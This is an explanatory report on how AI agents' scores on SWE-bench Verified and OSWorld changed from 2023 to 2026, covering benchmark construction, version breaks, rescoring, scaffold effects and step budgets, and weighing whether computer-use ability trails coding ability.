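# Comparing progress on software-engineering and computer-use benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

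## What the two kinds of benchmark ask an agent to do

SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks that developers use to report how much their AI systems can do without a person's help. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python software, and the system has to change the code to resolve each one. OSWorld consists of 369 ordinary tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing a slide deck or clearing a browser's cookies, which the system does inside a virtual machine. Both benchmarks came out in 2024. Over the next two years, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose early, while scores on OSWorld began lower and rose later. Because the benchmarks differ in many ways besides the skill each is supposed to measure, these scores alone don't show that AI is improving faster at programming than at using a computer, though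 people often read them that way and it may be true.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only turns input into output. An agent is a language model that repeatedly observes an environment, takes an action and sees the result. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. It supplies the prompts, tools, observations and rules for retrying. A model cannot open a file itself, for instance, so it writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's next input.

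So every score measures a model and its scaffold together. The earliest SWE-bench results show how much the scaffold can matter, because they involved no loop at all. The codebases in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) averaged 438,000 lines, far too long for any model's input at the time. The researchers used a keyword search to pick some files, gave those to the model with the bug report, and asked for a fix in a single attempt. At one of the input lengths they tried, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks this way and 4.8% when given the right files, so the lower score partly reflects how well the search worked.

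### From a bug report to a grade

One of the tasks OpenAI printed in full when it released SWE-bench Verified comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its `kernS` function turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` made the function crash with the error Python raises when a function reads a variable that has no value yet.

The agent receives the text of that report and a copy of the repository (all of the project's code) from before the fix. A typical agent would search for the function, run the user's example to reproduce the crash, find the path through the code where the variable never gets a value, edit a few lines and run the example again. It then submits a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add.

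The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. In this example, the test checks that `kernS` returns the correct expression for the user's input, so a patch that stops the crash but returns something else gets no credit. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these tests. The agent fails the task if any test in either group fails.

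Each project's maintainers had already written these tests, which made it possible to build the benchmark at scale. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the cases that installed and ran properly and in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, which they published in October 2023.

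The weakness of the method is that maintainers write tests for their own fix without considering other possible fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a fix must produce a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. An agent that did not see the real fix in training has almost no way to pass.

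OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was, and again on how likely its tests were to reject a correct solution. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI concedes that it was probably too strict. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many as it could of those estimated to take over an hour and drawing the rest at random. It released this set as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI developers went on to quote scores on this version.

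### From an instruction to an inspected desktop

In OSWorld, an agent works through a graphical user interface, or GUI (the windows, menus and buttons that a person operates with a mouse and keyboard). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a typical task in its review of the benchmark: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

Before the agent starts, a configuration file sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the evaluators can reset after each attempt. The machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and for this task it starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work like this, because that is when people tend to want help.

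The agent then gets a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of the elements on the screen), or both. It replies with a line of Python that performs an action, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text or pressing keys. The scaffold runs the line and returns a new view of the screen. To duplicate the slides, an agent might click the second-to-last thumbnail, hold Shift and click the last one, and then find the right command in a menu. If it has only a screenshot, it must work out the position of every target from the image. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done, declares it impossible, or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed per task. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allowed 15 steps in its first experiments. For 30 of its 369 tasks, the correct answer is to declare the task impossible.

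After that, a script inspects the machine. In a bookkeeping task that Xie and colleagues describe, the script brings the spreadsheet's window to the front, fetches the file and compares certain cells with a reference copy. In a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, it checks the browser's cookie data for any that remain from Amazon. The score doesn't depend on the agent's method, so an agent that rewrites the spreadsheet file with a short program scores the same as one that clicks through the menus. Xie and colleagues' scoring rule also allows partial credit, although XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, later described the scoring as pass or fail.

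OSWorld took far more manual work per task than SWE-bench because nobody had already written tests for its tasks. Nine computer-science students, all co-authors of the paper, spent more than three months and roughly 1,800 hours on it. They took tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, adapted 84 from other benchmarks, and wrote a starting state and a checking script for each. Two co-authors who had not prepared a given task then tried to complete it. OSWorld was released in April 2024 with 268 tasks that use one application and 101 that use several. Eight tasks need Google Drive, and most evaluations leave those out, so many scores cover 361 tasks.

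Each SWE-bench task uses a snapshot of a repository from one point in its history. OSWorld's machines have internet access, and some of its tasks depend on live websites, which can change their layout or block automated visitors. In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the benchmark. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports about 300 fixes, most of them to the graders rather than the tasks. Scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

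Two harder benchmarks have since come out. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a separate set of 108 desktop workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collects 1,865 coding problems from 41 repositories, and some of the problems could take a professional engineer days.

### The claim and its three readings

The idea that computer use trails coding appears in print in several forms, and they do not all assert the same thing.

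The most careful comparison comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. They were about two years behind but growing at a similar rate.

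Yu Su, who works on computer-use agents at Ohio State University, described the gap as a modern form of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Su's *Computer Use* (2025) contrasts gold-medal results in mathematics and rapid progress in coding with computer-use agents' scores of only 30–60% on benchmarks of mostly simple tasks. He attributes the difference to mathematics and code being formal systems, whereas every website and application has its own names, order of steps and unwritten rules. He thought the field might face a "long slog" of years before such agents became truly autonomous.

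*Programming with Pixels* (2025) comes closer to an experiment because it keeps the subject matter fixed and varies the interface. It tested computer-use agents on software engineering tasks, which they had to do by looking at a code editor and operating it visually. Across 15 kinds of task, these agents did significantly worse than specialised coding agents. This suggests that working through a screen was itself a source of difficulty, at least for the models of early 2025, but it doesn't show how fast that difficulty was shrinking.

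Claims that computer use trails coding can concern level, timing or rate. The claim about level is that, on a given date, agents complete a smaller share of computer-use tasks than coding tasks, or can only manage shorter ones. Su's percentages and the result from *Programming with Pixels* are of this kind. The claim about timing is that computer use follows the same path as coding but started later. Some of that delay could be due to release dates, since OSWorld appeared six months after SWE-bench. The claim about rate is that, from a comparable starting point, computer use gains less in the same time. Only the claim about rate means that coding is advancing faster, and METR's estimates count against it, though they support the other two.

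Lower scores, slower progress and a later start are easy to confuse, because a later start alone can produce lower scores and make progress look slower. In an invented example, coding scores climb steadily from 10% to 80% over 24 months and then stop, and computer-use scores make the same climb at the same rate a year later. Coding is 35 points ahead at both month 12 (45% against 10%) and month 24 (80% against 45%). Someone comparing gains in the first year would conclude that coding was improving much faster, but would conclude the opposite in the third year, when computer use gains 35 points and coding gains none.

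The claim about level also depends on when it was made. Su was writing when the best computer-use agents still failed a large share of simple tasks. By June 2026, XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) could cite a score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which on its face suggests that desktop use is "largely solved". The paper rejects that conclusion, arguing that the older tasks are short and narrow. Whether computer use is still at a lower level therefore depends a good deal on which benchmark is used to measure it.

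Telling the readings apart takes several checks, and the order matters, because most of them change the numbers that the next one needs:

1. Collect dated scores for both benchmarks from the developers' and benchmark teams' own pages, and keep OSWorld apart from OSWorld-Verified.
2. Hold the scaffold and the step budget constant, or at least find out how far they move a score.
3. Choose a measure of rate. Percentage points per month are the obvious choice, but as the invented case shows, they can mislead.
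4. Correct for difficulty. A desktop job that takes a person two minutes and a code repair that takes an hour are not equal units of progress.
5. Find the practical ceiling of each benchmark, given its faulty tasks and what people score on it. On the original OSWorld, people managed about 72%.
6. Check that computer-use scores measure use of the screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can solve many supposed GUI tasks from the command line.
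7. Repeat the comparison on other suites, among them OSWorld 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, to see whether the pattern belongs to the two skills or only to these two sets of tasks.

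## Collecting the two series of scores

The highest scores on SWE-bench Verified come almost entirely from developers' launch announcements. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a tracker last updated on 28 May 2026, collects these announcements. OSWorld-Verified has had an official list of checked results since July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the benchmark team's workbook as of 7 August 2026, with the date, step limit and number of runs for each result. Steel.dev's OSWorld page runs to 11 October 2026 but mostly lists developers' own figures. For Anthropic's Mythos-class models, the trade magazine R&D World (2026) tabulated scores from the company's technical documents, including the *System Card* (2026) of 9 June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

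The table below gives the high points of each series, not every record. It follows single models where possible. "By" before a date means that the score became public on or before that date.

| Series | Date | Model or system | Score | Who ran it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full set | Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Benchmark team | Jimenez and colleagues |
| SWE-bench, full set | Aug 2024 | Best agent on the leaderboard | 20% | Leaderboard entry | OpenAI |
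| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 33.2% | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | 49.0% | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Verified | About Aug 2025 | Best published score, model unnamed | 74.9% | Not stated | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | By Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| SWE-bench Verified | By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic | R&D World |
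| SWE-bench Verified | Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic | R&D World |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | Best model tested at release | 12.24% | Benchmark team | Xie and colleagues |
| OSWorld | Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | 22.0% (14.9% with fewer steps) | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OSWorld | Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 32.6% at 50 steps | Figure from the Agent S2 paper | Steel.dev |
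| OSWorld-Verified | Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Benchmark team | Yutori |
| OSWorld-Verified | Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld-Verified | By Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld-Verified | Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld-Verified | Apr 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | On the benchmark team's list | Yutori |
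| OSWorld-Verified | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Anthropic | R&D World |
| OSWorld-Verified | Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (rescored) | 85.4% | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld-Verified | Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | On the benchmark team's list | Yutori |
| OSWorld-Verified | By Oct 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Alibaba | Steel.dev |

People usually quote the launch score of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent as 38.1%, but its 32.6% score is a little easier to compare with other results. OpenAI allowed 50 steps for the 32.6% score, the same limit used in many later runs, and a different number for the 38.1%.

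Following single models also leaves out some higher scores from what XLANG Lab calls agentic frameworks, which combine one or more models in a fixed workflow. CoACT-1, a framework, reached 60.8% on OSWorld-Verified in August 2025, when the best single model had 43.9%. Another framework, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, has the highest score in the workbook, 90.2%, dated 25 July 2026. Leaving out frameworks affects the timing less than those gaps suggest. A framework passed 60% on 4 August 2025, about eight weeks before Claude Sonnet 4.5 did at the end of September. A framework passed 72% in December 2025, and Opus 4.6 did so in February. Coding scores also come from a mix of systems. According to SWE-bench, its Verified leaderboard includes everything from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, and the team keeps a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing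 the models themselves.

The date listed for a score can also be misleading. Dozens of entries in the OSWorld-Verified workbook are dated 28 July 2025, when the benchmark team published its reruns. One of them is Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35.8%, though the version number in its name shows that the model dates from February. Plotting scores by run date would make computer use appear to improve suddenly in a single day. It is safer to record both dates and plot by the model's release date, especially when measuring how many months one benchmark trails the other.

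### Models with scores on both benchmarks

Comparing the best score on each benchmark often means comparing different companies' models, and a company may have trained hard for one kind of task and neglected the other. Comparing the same model's scores on both kinds of task avoids that problem and leaves less room to pick a favourable winner on each side.

Most of the pairs come from Anthropic, since it has reported scores on both benchmarks for several generations of models. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports the first pair. Anthropic later changed its OSWorld-Verified scaffold and rescored some older models, so those models have two scores. For Opus 4.7, the original score is 78.0%, according to the aggregator LLM Stats, and the revised score is 82.8%, according to the software vendor Vellum, which cites the Opus 4.8 system card.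 Each gap in the last column is the difference between the two scores in a pair.

| Model | Date | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld or OSWorld-Verified | Gap in points | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Oct 2024 | 49.0% | 14.9%; 22.0% with more steps (original OSWorld) | 34.1; 27.0 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By Dec 2025 | 80.9% | 66.3% | 14.6 | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 80.8% | 72.7% | 8.1 | Steel.dev |
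| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 80.6% | 76.2% | 4.4 | Steel.dev, Vellum |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 87.6% | 78.0%, rescored 82.8% | 9.6, then 4.8 | LLM Stats, Vellum |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | 93.9% | 79.6%, rescored 85.4% | 14.3, then 8.5 | R&D World, Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 88.6% | 83.4% | 5.2 | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 | R&D World |
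| Claude Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 10.5 | R&D World |

Every model in the table scores higher on coding than on computer use, so the gap isn't caused by comparing different companies. It has shrunk from 27 or 34 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, depending on which OSWorld score is used, to about 5 points for Opus 4.8.

The gap does not narrow steadily, because Anthropic's two lines of models differ. In the Opus line it fell from 14.6 points to about 5 over roughly half a year. The clearest case is the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the coding score barely changed (80.9% and 80.8%) while the computer-use score rose by more than 6 points. The Mythos models and Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, have a wider gap of 8.5 to 10.5 points. They score 5 to 7 points above Opus 4.8 on coding but only about 2 points above it on OSWorld-Verified. An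 analyst who compares Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, released within weeks of each other, could therefore report that the gap had doubled. That difference probably doesn't reflect a change in the pace of progress, since Mythos Preview already had a gap of 8.5 points before either model came out.

Google contributes one pair of scores, which is slightly weaker evidence because Google reported only the coding score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The computer-use score comes from a comparison table in Anthropic's system card. The scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 also come from two sources. Its developer reported 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and the official OSWorld-Verified list gives 73.1%, about 7 points lower. Both pairs fall within the range of Anthropic's models from the same months, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one company.

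OpenAI's coding and computer-use figures barely overlap. GPT-5.2 has a coding score of 80.0%, and the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have OSWorld-Verified scores of 75.0% and 78.7%. In between, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having seen the tasks in training. The coding series therefore loses one of the largest developers just as OpenAI's computer-use scores approach 80%.

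### From the full SWE-bench set to Verified

The first break in the coding series comes in August 2024, when reporting moved from the full set to SWE-bench Verified. One model, GPT-4o, has scores on both sides of this break, and its score doubled although the model had not improved. It had scored 16% on the full set with an open-source scaffold called Agentless, and OpenAI measured 33.2% on Verified with the same scaffold.

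The jump could have come from including easier tasks or from removing impossible ones. OpenAI tried to separate these explanations by comparing scores within bands of estimated difficulty. Scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold most of the tasks. A shift towards easy tasks would not by itself have raised those scores, so the result supports OpenAI's view that the full set had understated what agents could do. The mix did also shift towards easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of the Verified tasks are estimated to take over an hour, compared with roughly 22% of the full set.

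Joining the two parts of the coding series into one line exaggerates the early rise in scores, because the parts use different task sets. Scores rose about 31 points in ten months, from Claude 2's 1.96% to GPT-4o's 33.2%, but 17 of those points came from changing the task set.

For the early period, staying with the full set is a better fix than doubling every score from before the break. The full set's leaderboard continued after August 2024, and its best score rose from 20% that month to 33.83% in April 2025, with an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling factor is based on one model with one scaffold, and OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, with default or closest-documented settings. The factor also can't hold across the range, because an agent that solved 60% of the full set could not solve 120% of Verified.

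### The OSWorld revision of July 2025

The break in the OSWorld scores is harder to measure. XLANG Lab replaced the old benchmark at the same address, so anyone who downloaded the tasks after 28 July 2025 got the new version. The changes could push scores up or down.

Most of these changes should have raised scores. The old graders rejected some correct work, so the team loosened them. In one task, the agent must join two CSV files, but the instructions don't say what to do with the header rows. The new grader accepts any valid way of joining them. Another task requires double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the agent may now leave the empty line between them unchanged. The team also repaired tasks that live websites had broken, for instance by replacing the ticket site SeatGeek with Ticketek. Some tasks had failed before the agent began. One setup script pressed the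 down key eight times to place a cursor before the word processor had finished loading.

Other changes ruled out methods that agents might have used. The new instructions for some image tasks require agents to use only GIMP's built-in features, and other new instructions forbid opening a separate browser. A clearer instruction may help a capable agent but lower the score of one that relied on a shortcut.

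Sources disagree about how much the task instructions changed. XLANG Lab reports that it reworded tasks only when it had to, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI describes the same release as updating most of the task instructions. Both could be partly right if many of the edits were trivial, and comparing the task files from before and after the release would settle the question. Until someone publishes that comparison, it seems unwise to assume that the changes were as small as XLANG Lab intended.

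A few models have scores from both before and after the revision. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 32.6% before and 31.3% after, both at 50 steps. Alibaba reported 8.8% for its Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 5.0% in XLANG Lab's rerun, and the smaller 32B version went from 5.9% to 3.9%. All three scores fell, which is surprising because the revision mostly made the grading more forgiving.

The likely explanation is that different people ran the two versions. XLANG Lab had to write its own scaffold for the OpenAI agent, drawing on published examples, and may have got less out of the model than OpenAI did. Developers may also have chosen settings that suited their own models. These pairs therefore don't isolate the effect of the revision. They are still evidence against the idea that OSWorld scores jumped in 2025 mainly because the benchmark became easier, since a large effect of that kind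 should have been visible in at least one of the three pairs. A clean test would run the same scaffold on both versions, but some of the old tasks depended on live websites that have since changed.

### Edits after the revision

Epoch AI found that OSWorld's maintainers had edited about another 10% of the task instructions since July 2025, which it calls highly atypical for a benchmark that isn't meant to be updated continually. If an edit makes an impossible task possible, a model tested afterward can earn a point that models tested earlier could not.

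Edits to 10% of the 361 tasks, or about 36, could raise the score by at most 10 points, even if every edit turned a certain failure into a success. The real effect must be smaller, because agents already solved some of those tasks, but it is still not negligible when the gap between the two benchmarks is only 5 or 10 points. Epoch AI also made its count when the best scores were almost 70%, so the count can't include edits made as scores rose to 86%.

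These edits are harder to handle than the July revision because they have no version name. Epoch AI notes that many people don't use even the "Verified" label, and still write plain "OSWorld" for results on the revised tasks. A score without a date could therefore come from any of several versions of the benchmark.

### Rescored models and how to mark a break

The most recent break in the series came in 2026 from a developer rather than a benchmark team. Anthropic fixed a fault in the zoom tool of its OSWorld-Verified scaffold and raised the limit on how much text a model can produce per turn. This increased Opus 4.7's score by 4.8 points and Mythos Preview's by 5.8, though neither model had changed.

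Ignoring the correction badly distorts the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. LLM Stats lists a computer-use improvement of 5.4 points from the first to the second, with a note that the scaffold had changed. With the rescored figure for Opus 4.7, the improvement is 0.6 points, slightly less than the 1.0-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified. An analyst who missed the note would conclude that computer use had advanced five times as fast as coding.

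There is better evidence for the size of this break than for any other in either series, because the same developer ran the same models before and after it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports the organisation's own runs of the coding benchmark, is a good example of how to handle such breaks. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new version number, retested key models, and removed the older results from its default graph.

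Someone assembling scores from many sources can do something similar:

- Plot each version of a benchmark as a separate line and leave a gap where the version changes. The full set and Verified should never share a line, and neither should OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified.
- Where a model has scores on both sides, show both points and name the model. Estimate a correction only if several such models agree and the same scaffold produced both scores.
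- Keep the original figure when a developer rescores a model, together with the date of the new one. Use revised figures with revised figures when comparing models.
- Note the number of tasks and the date on which the evaluator downloaded them. For OSWorld, the download date is the only way to place a result among the unnamed edits.

Under these rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pair of scores from October 2024 can't be joined to the later ones, because its OSWorld score predates the revision. The fall in the gap from about 30 points to about 5 therefore includes the revision's effect, the size of which is unknown. The fall from 14.6 points for Opus 4.5 to about 5 for Opus 4.8 came after the revision but includes the effect of Anthropic's change of scaffold. If that change was worth about 5 points to Opus 4.5, as it was to Opus 4.7, roughly half of this fall would disappear. That is a guess from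 two rescored models, and nobody appears to have published a rescored figure for Opus 4.5.

### Developers' own scores and independent runs

Developers benefit from high scores and know best how to run their own models, so self-reported scores are likely to be higher than independent ones. Before the revision, XLANG Lab also saw that evaluators each kept their own copy of the environment, and that some altered tasks in ways that raised their scores. It set up the verified list partly for this reason.

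For most entries on that list, XLANG Lab runs the developer's agent on its own machines, but a trusted institution may instead submit its monitoring data and a record of what its agent did. Checking a submitted run is useful, but it is weaker evidence than repeating the run independently.

For recent models tested under similar conditions, the developers' scores agree well with those on the official list. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an average of four runs, and the official list has 62.9%. For Fable 5, the developer's figure is 85.0% and the official one is 86.0%. Kimi K2.5 has 63.3% in both places, which could mean that both figures describe the same run. The developer's figure is no higher than the official one in any of these cases.

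Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception. Anthropic reports a score of 78.5%, while the official list gives 72.1%. The official result dates from March 2026, and Anthropic's figure comes from its revised scaffold. The 6.4-point difference is about what the rescoring of other models would suggest, so exaggeration isn't needed to explain it. The choice of figure still changes the comparison with coding considerably, because Sonnet 4.6's SWE-bench Verified score of 79.6% is 1.1 points above Anthropic's figure and 7.5 points above the official one.

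Small differences between these scores carry little information. Most entries on the official list come from a single run. Among those with more, Holo3-35B-A3B has a standard deviation of 2.2 points over two runs, and the Agent S3 framework with GPT-5 has one of 1.5 points over ten. Qwen3.8-Max's 0.1-point lead over Fable 5 could easily disappear if someone ran both again.

Independent evidence on coding is more scattered. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Developers have made similar exclusions. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic's later releases use all 500. Epoch AI calculates that its exclusions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, but it expects a much smaller effect in practice, and for GPT-5 Mini the effect was 0.1 points.

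Other independent results can't be compared directly with the developers' figures. SWE-bench's own team reported 65% in July 2025 for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. That is 10 points below the best published score about a month later, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the simple scaffold. A group at Princeton confirmed 72.00% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which uses only some of the tasks. Anthropic itself reported the highest coding scores, from 93.9% to 95.5%.

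Choosing between company-reported scores and those on the official list matters most for timing. In October 2025, the company TheAGI reported that its system OSAgent scored 76.26% on OSWorld. The best result on the official list that month was 69.9%, and no system on the list exceeded 76.26% until April 2026. Accepting the company's figure means dating computer use's arrival at that level half a year earlier. Wrongly accepting or rejecting it would therefore cause a large error in measuring how far computer use trails coding.

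## Holding the scaffold constant

A score can rise without any change to the model if developers improve the scaffold, raise the step budget, or let the agent try each task several times and submit one attempt. Both coding and computer-use scores have gained from such changes. If coding gained first, part of the delay between the two benchmarks has little to do with what the models can do.

### One model in several coding scaffolds

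In August 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified with several open-source scaffolds, and the model's best score was 33.2%, with Agentless. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the same model scored 23% with another scaffold, SWE-agent, so the scaffold alone made a difference of about 10 points.

SWE-agent gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a tool for searching a directory, and an editor with a linter, a program that catches basic coding mistakes. The model decides what to do at each turn. Agentless removes most of those decisions by taking the model through a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, writing a fix and checking it, so it isn't quite an agent in the sense used here. GPT-4o's better score with Agentless suggests that in mid-2024 the model was still poor at directing its own work, though OpenAI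 ran each scaffold only once.

Older models depended on the scaffold even more. OpenAI points out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the full benchmark, ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with one called CodeR.

The effect has shrunk since then but is still large. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Brand and Denain found a bigger gap for DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. A model that could have fixed the bug can therefore score low because it used the scaffold's commands incorrectly.

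The choice of scaffold can also change the measured gap between models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The full model scored 50.5% with Terminus-2 and 54.7% with Codex. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 37.4% and 52.1%. The full model's lead over nano was therefore 13.1 points with Terminus-2 and 2.6 with Codex. Even with Codex, CAIS's score for the full model was 3 points below the 57.7% that OpenAI reported.

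### What a minimal scaffold shows

One way to separate a model's effect on scores from the scaffold's is to give every model the same simple scaffold. mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line program behind the "Bash Only" leaderboard, gives the model a command line and a basic loop, with no special tools. SWE-bench uses one configuration for all models and makes only general fixes to it, without tuning it for higher scores.

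A scaffold as simple as mini-SWE-agent would have worked badly in early 2024. According to SWE-bench (2025), building agents then mostly meant working around the models' "silly behavior", such as running a failed command again unchanged. Better models need less of this help. GPT-5 Mini, a small model, scored 59.9% with mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4o's best result with the more elaborate scaffolds of 2024 was almost 27 points lower. Since the later score came with less help, scaffolding can't explain the increase. Memorised tasks might explain some of it, but most of the rise in coding scores after mid-2024 seems to have come from the models.

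A minimal scaffold has its own bias, because developers train their models to use particular tools. Epoch AI therefore supplies a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style in its own runs. It recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out the most AI can do.

Scaffolds that are meant to be fixed also change over time. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model call a tool, and SWE-bench warns that their results may not be comparable. Developers change their own setups too. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's published scores, notes that Anthropic dropped its custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42% with a modified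 prompt, compared with the 80.8% usually quoted. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, so Opus 4.6 is slightly better with the modified prompt and slightly worse without it.

### Several attempts at the same task

Some scaffolds run several attempts in parallel and submit only one for grading. In coding, each attempt produces a patch. The scaffold has no access to the hidden tests, so it selects a patch by other means, such as running the project's existing tests or having a model compare the patches.

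When an agent makes several attempts at a task and submits one, its score depends on both the attempts and how it chooses among them. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task and makes four independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The agent would score about 94% if it always picked a successful attempt when there was one, and 50% if it picked at random. A published score from four attempts could fall anywhere in that range, and a user can't tell from it how often a single attempt works.

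Agent S3, a computer-use framework from Simular, gives an idea of the size of the effect. In the official OSWorld-Verified results reproduced by Yutori, Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it chose from ten attempts. Both rows list a step limit of 100, but ten attempts can use up to 1,000 steps in total.

This method also suits coding better than desktop work outside a benchmark, because a programmer can discard nine patches and keep the tenth, while an agent can't take back emails it has sent or flights it has booked. On OSWorld, an agent can make ten clean attempts only because the virtual machine resets.

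### Step budgets on OSWorld

The step budget makes more difference to computer-use scores than almost any other setting. The official list includes several systems tested at 15, 50 and 100 steps:

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
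| CoACT-1 (framework) | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

All five models do much better with 50 steps than with 15. Beyond 50, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 gain nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gains almost 5 points. A possible reason is that weaker models get stuck and use the extra steps to repeat their mistakes.

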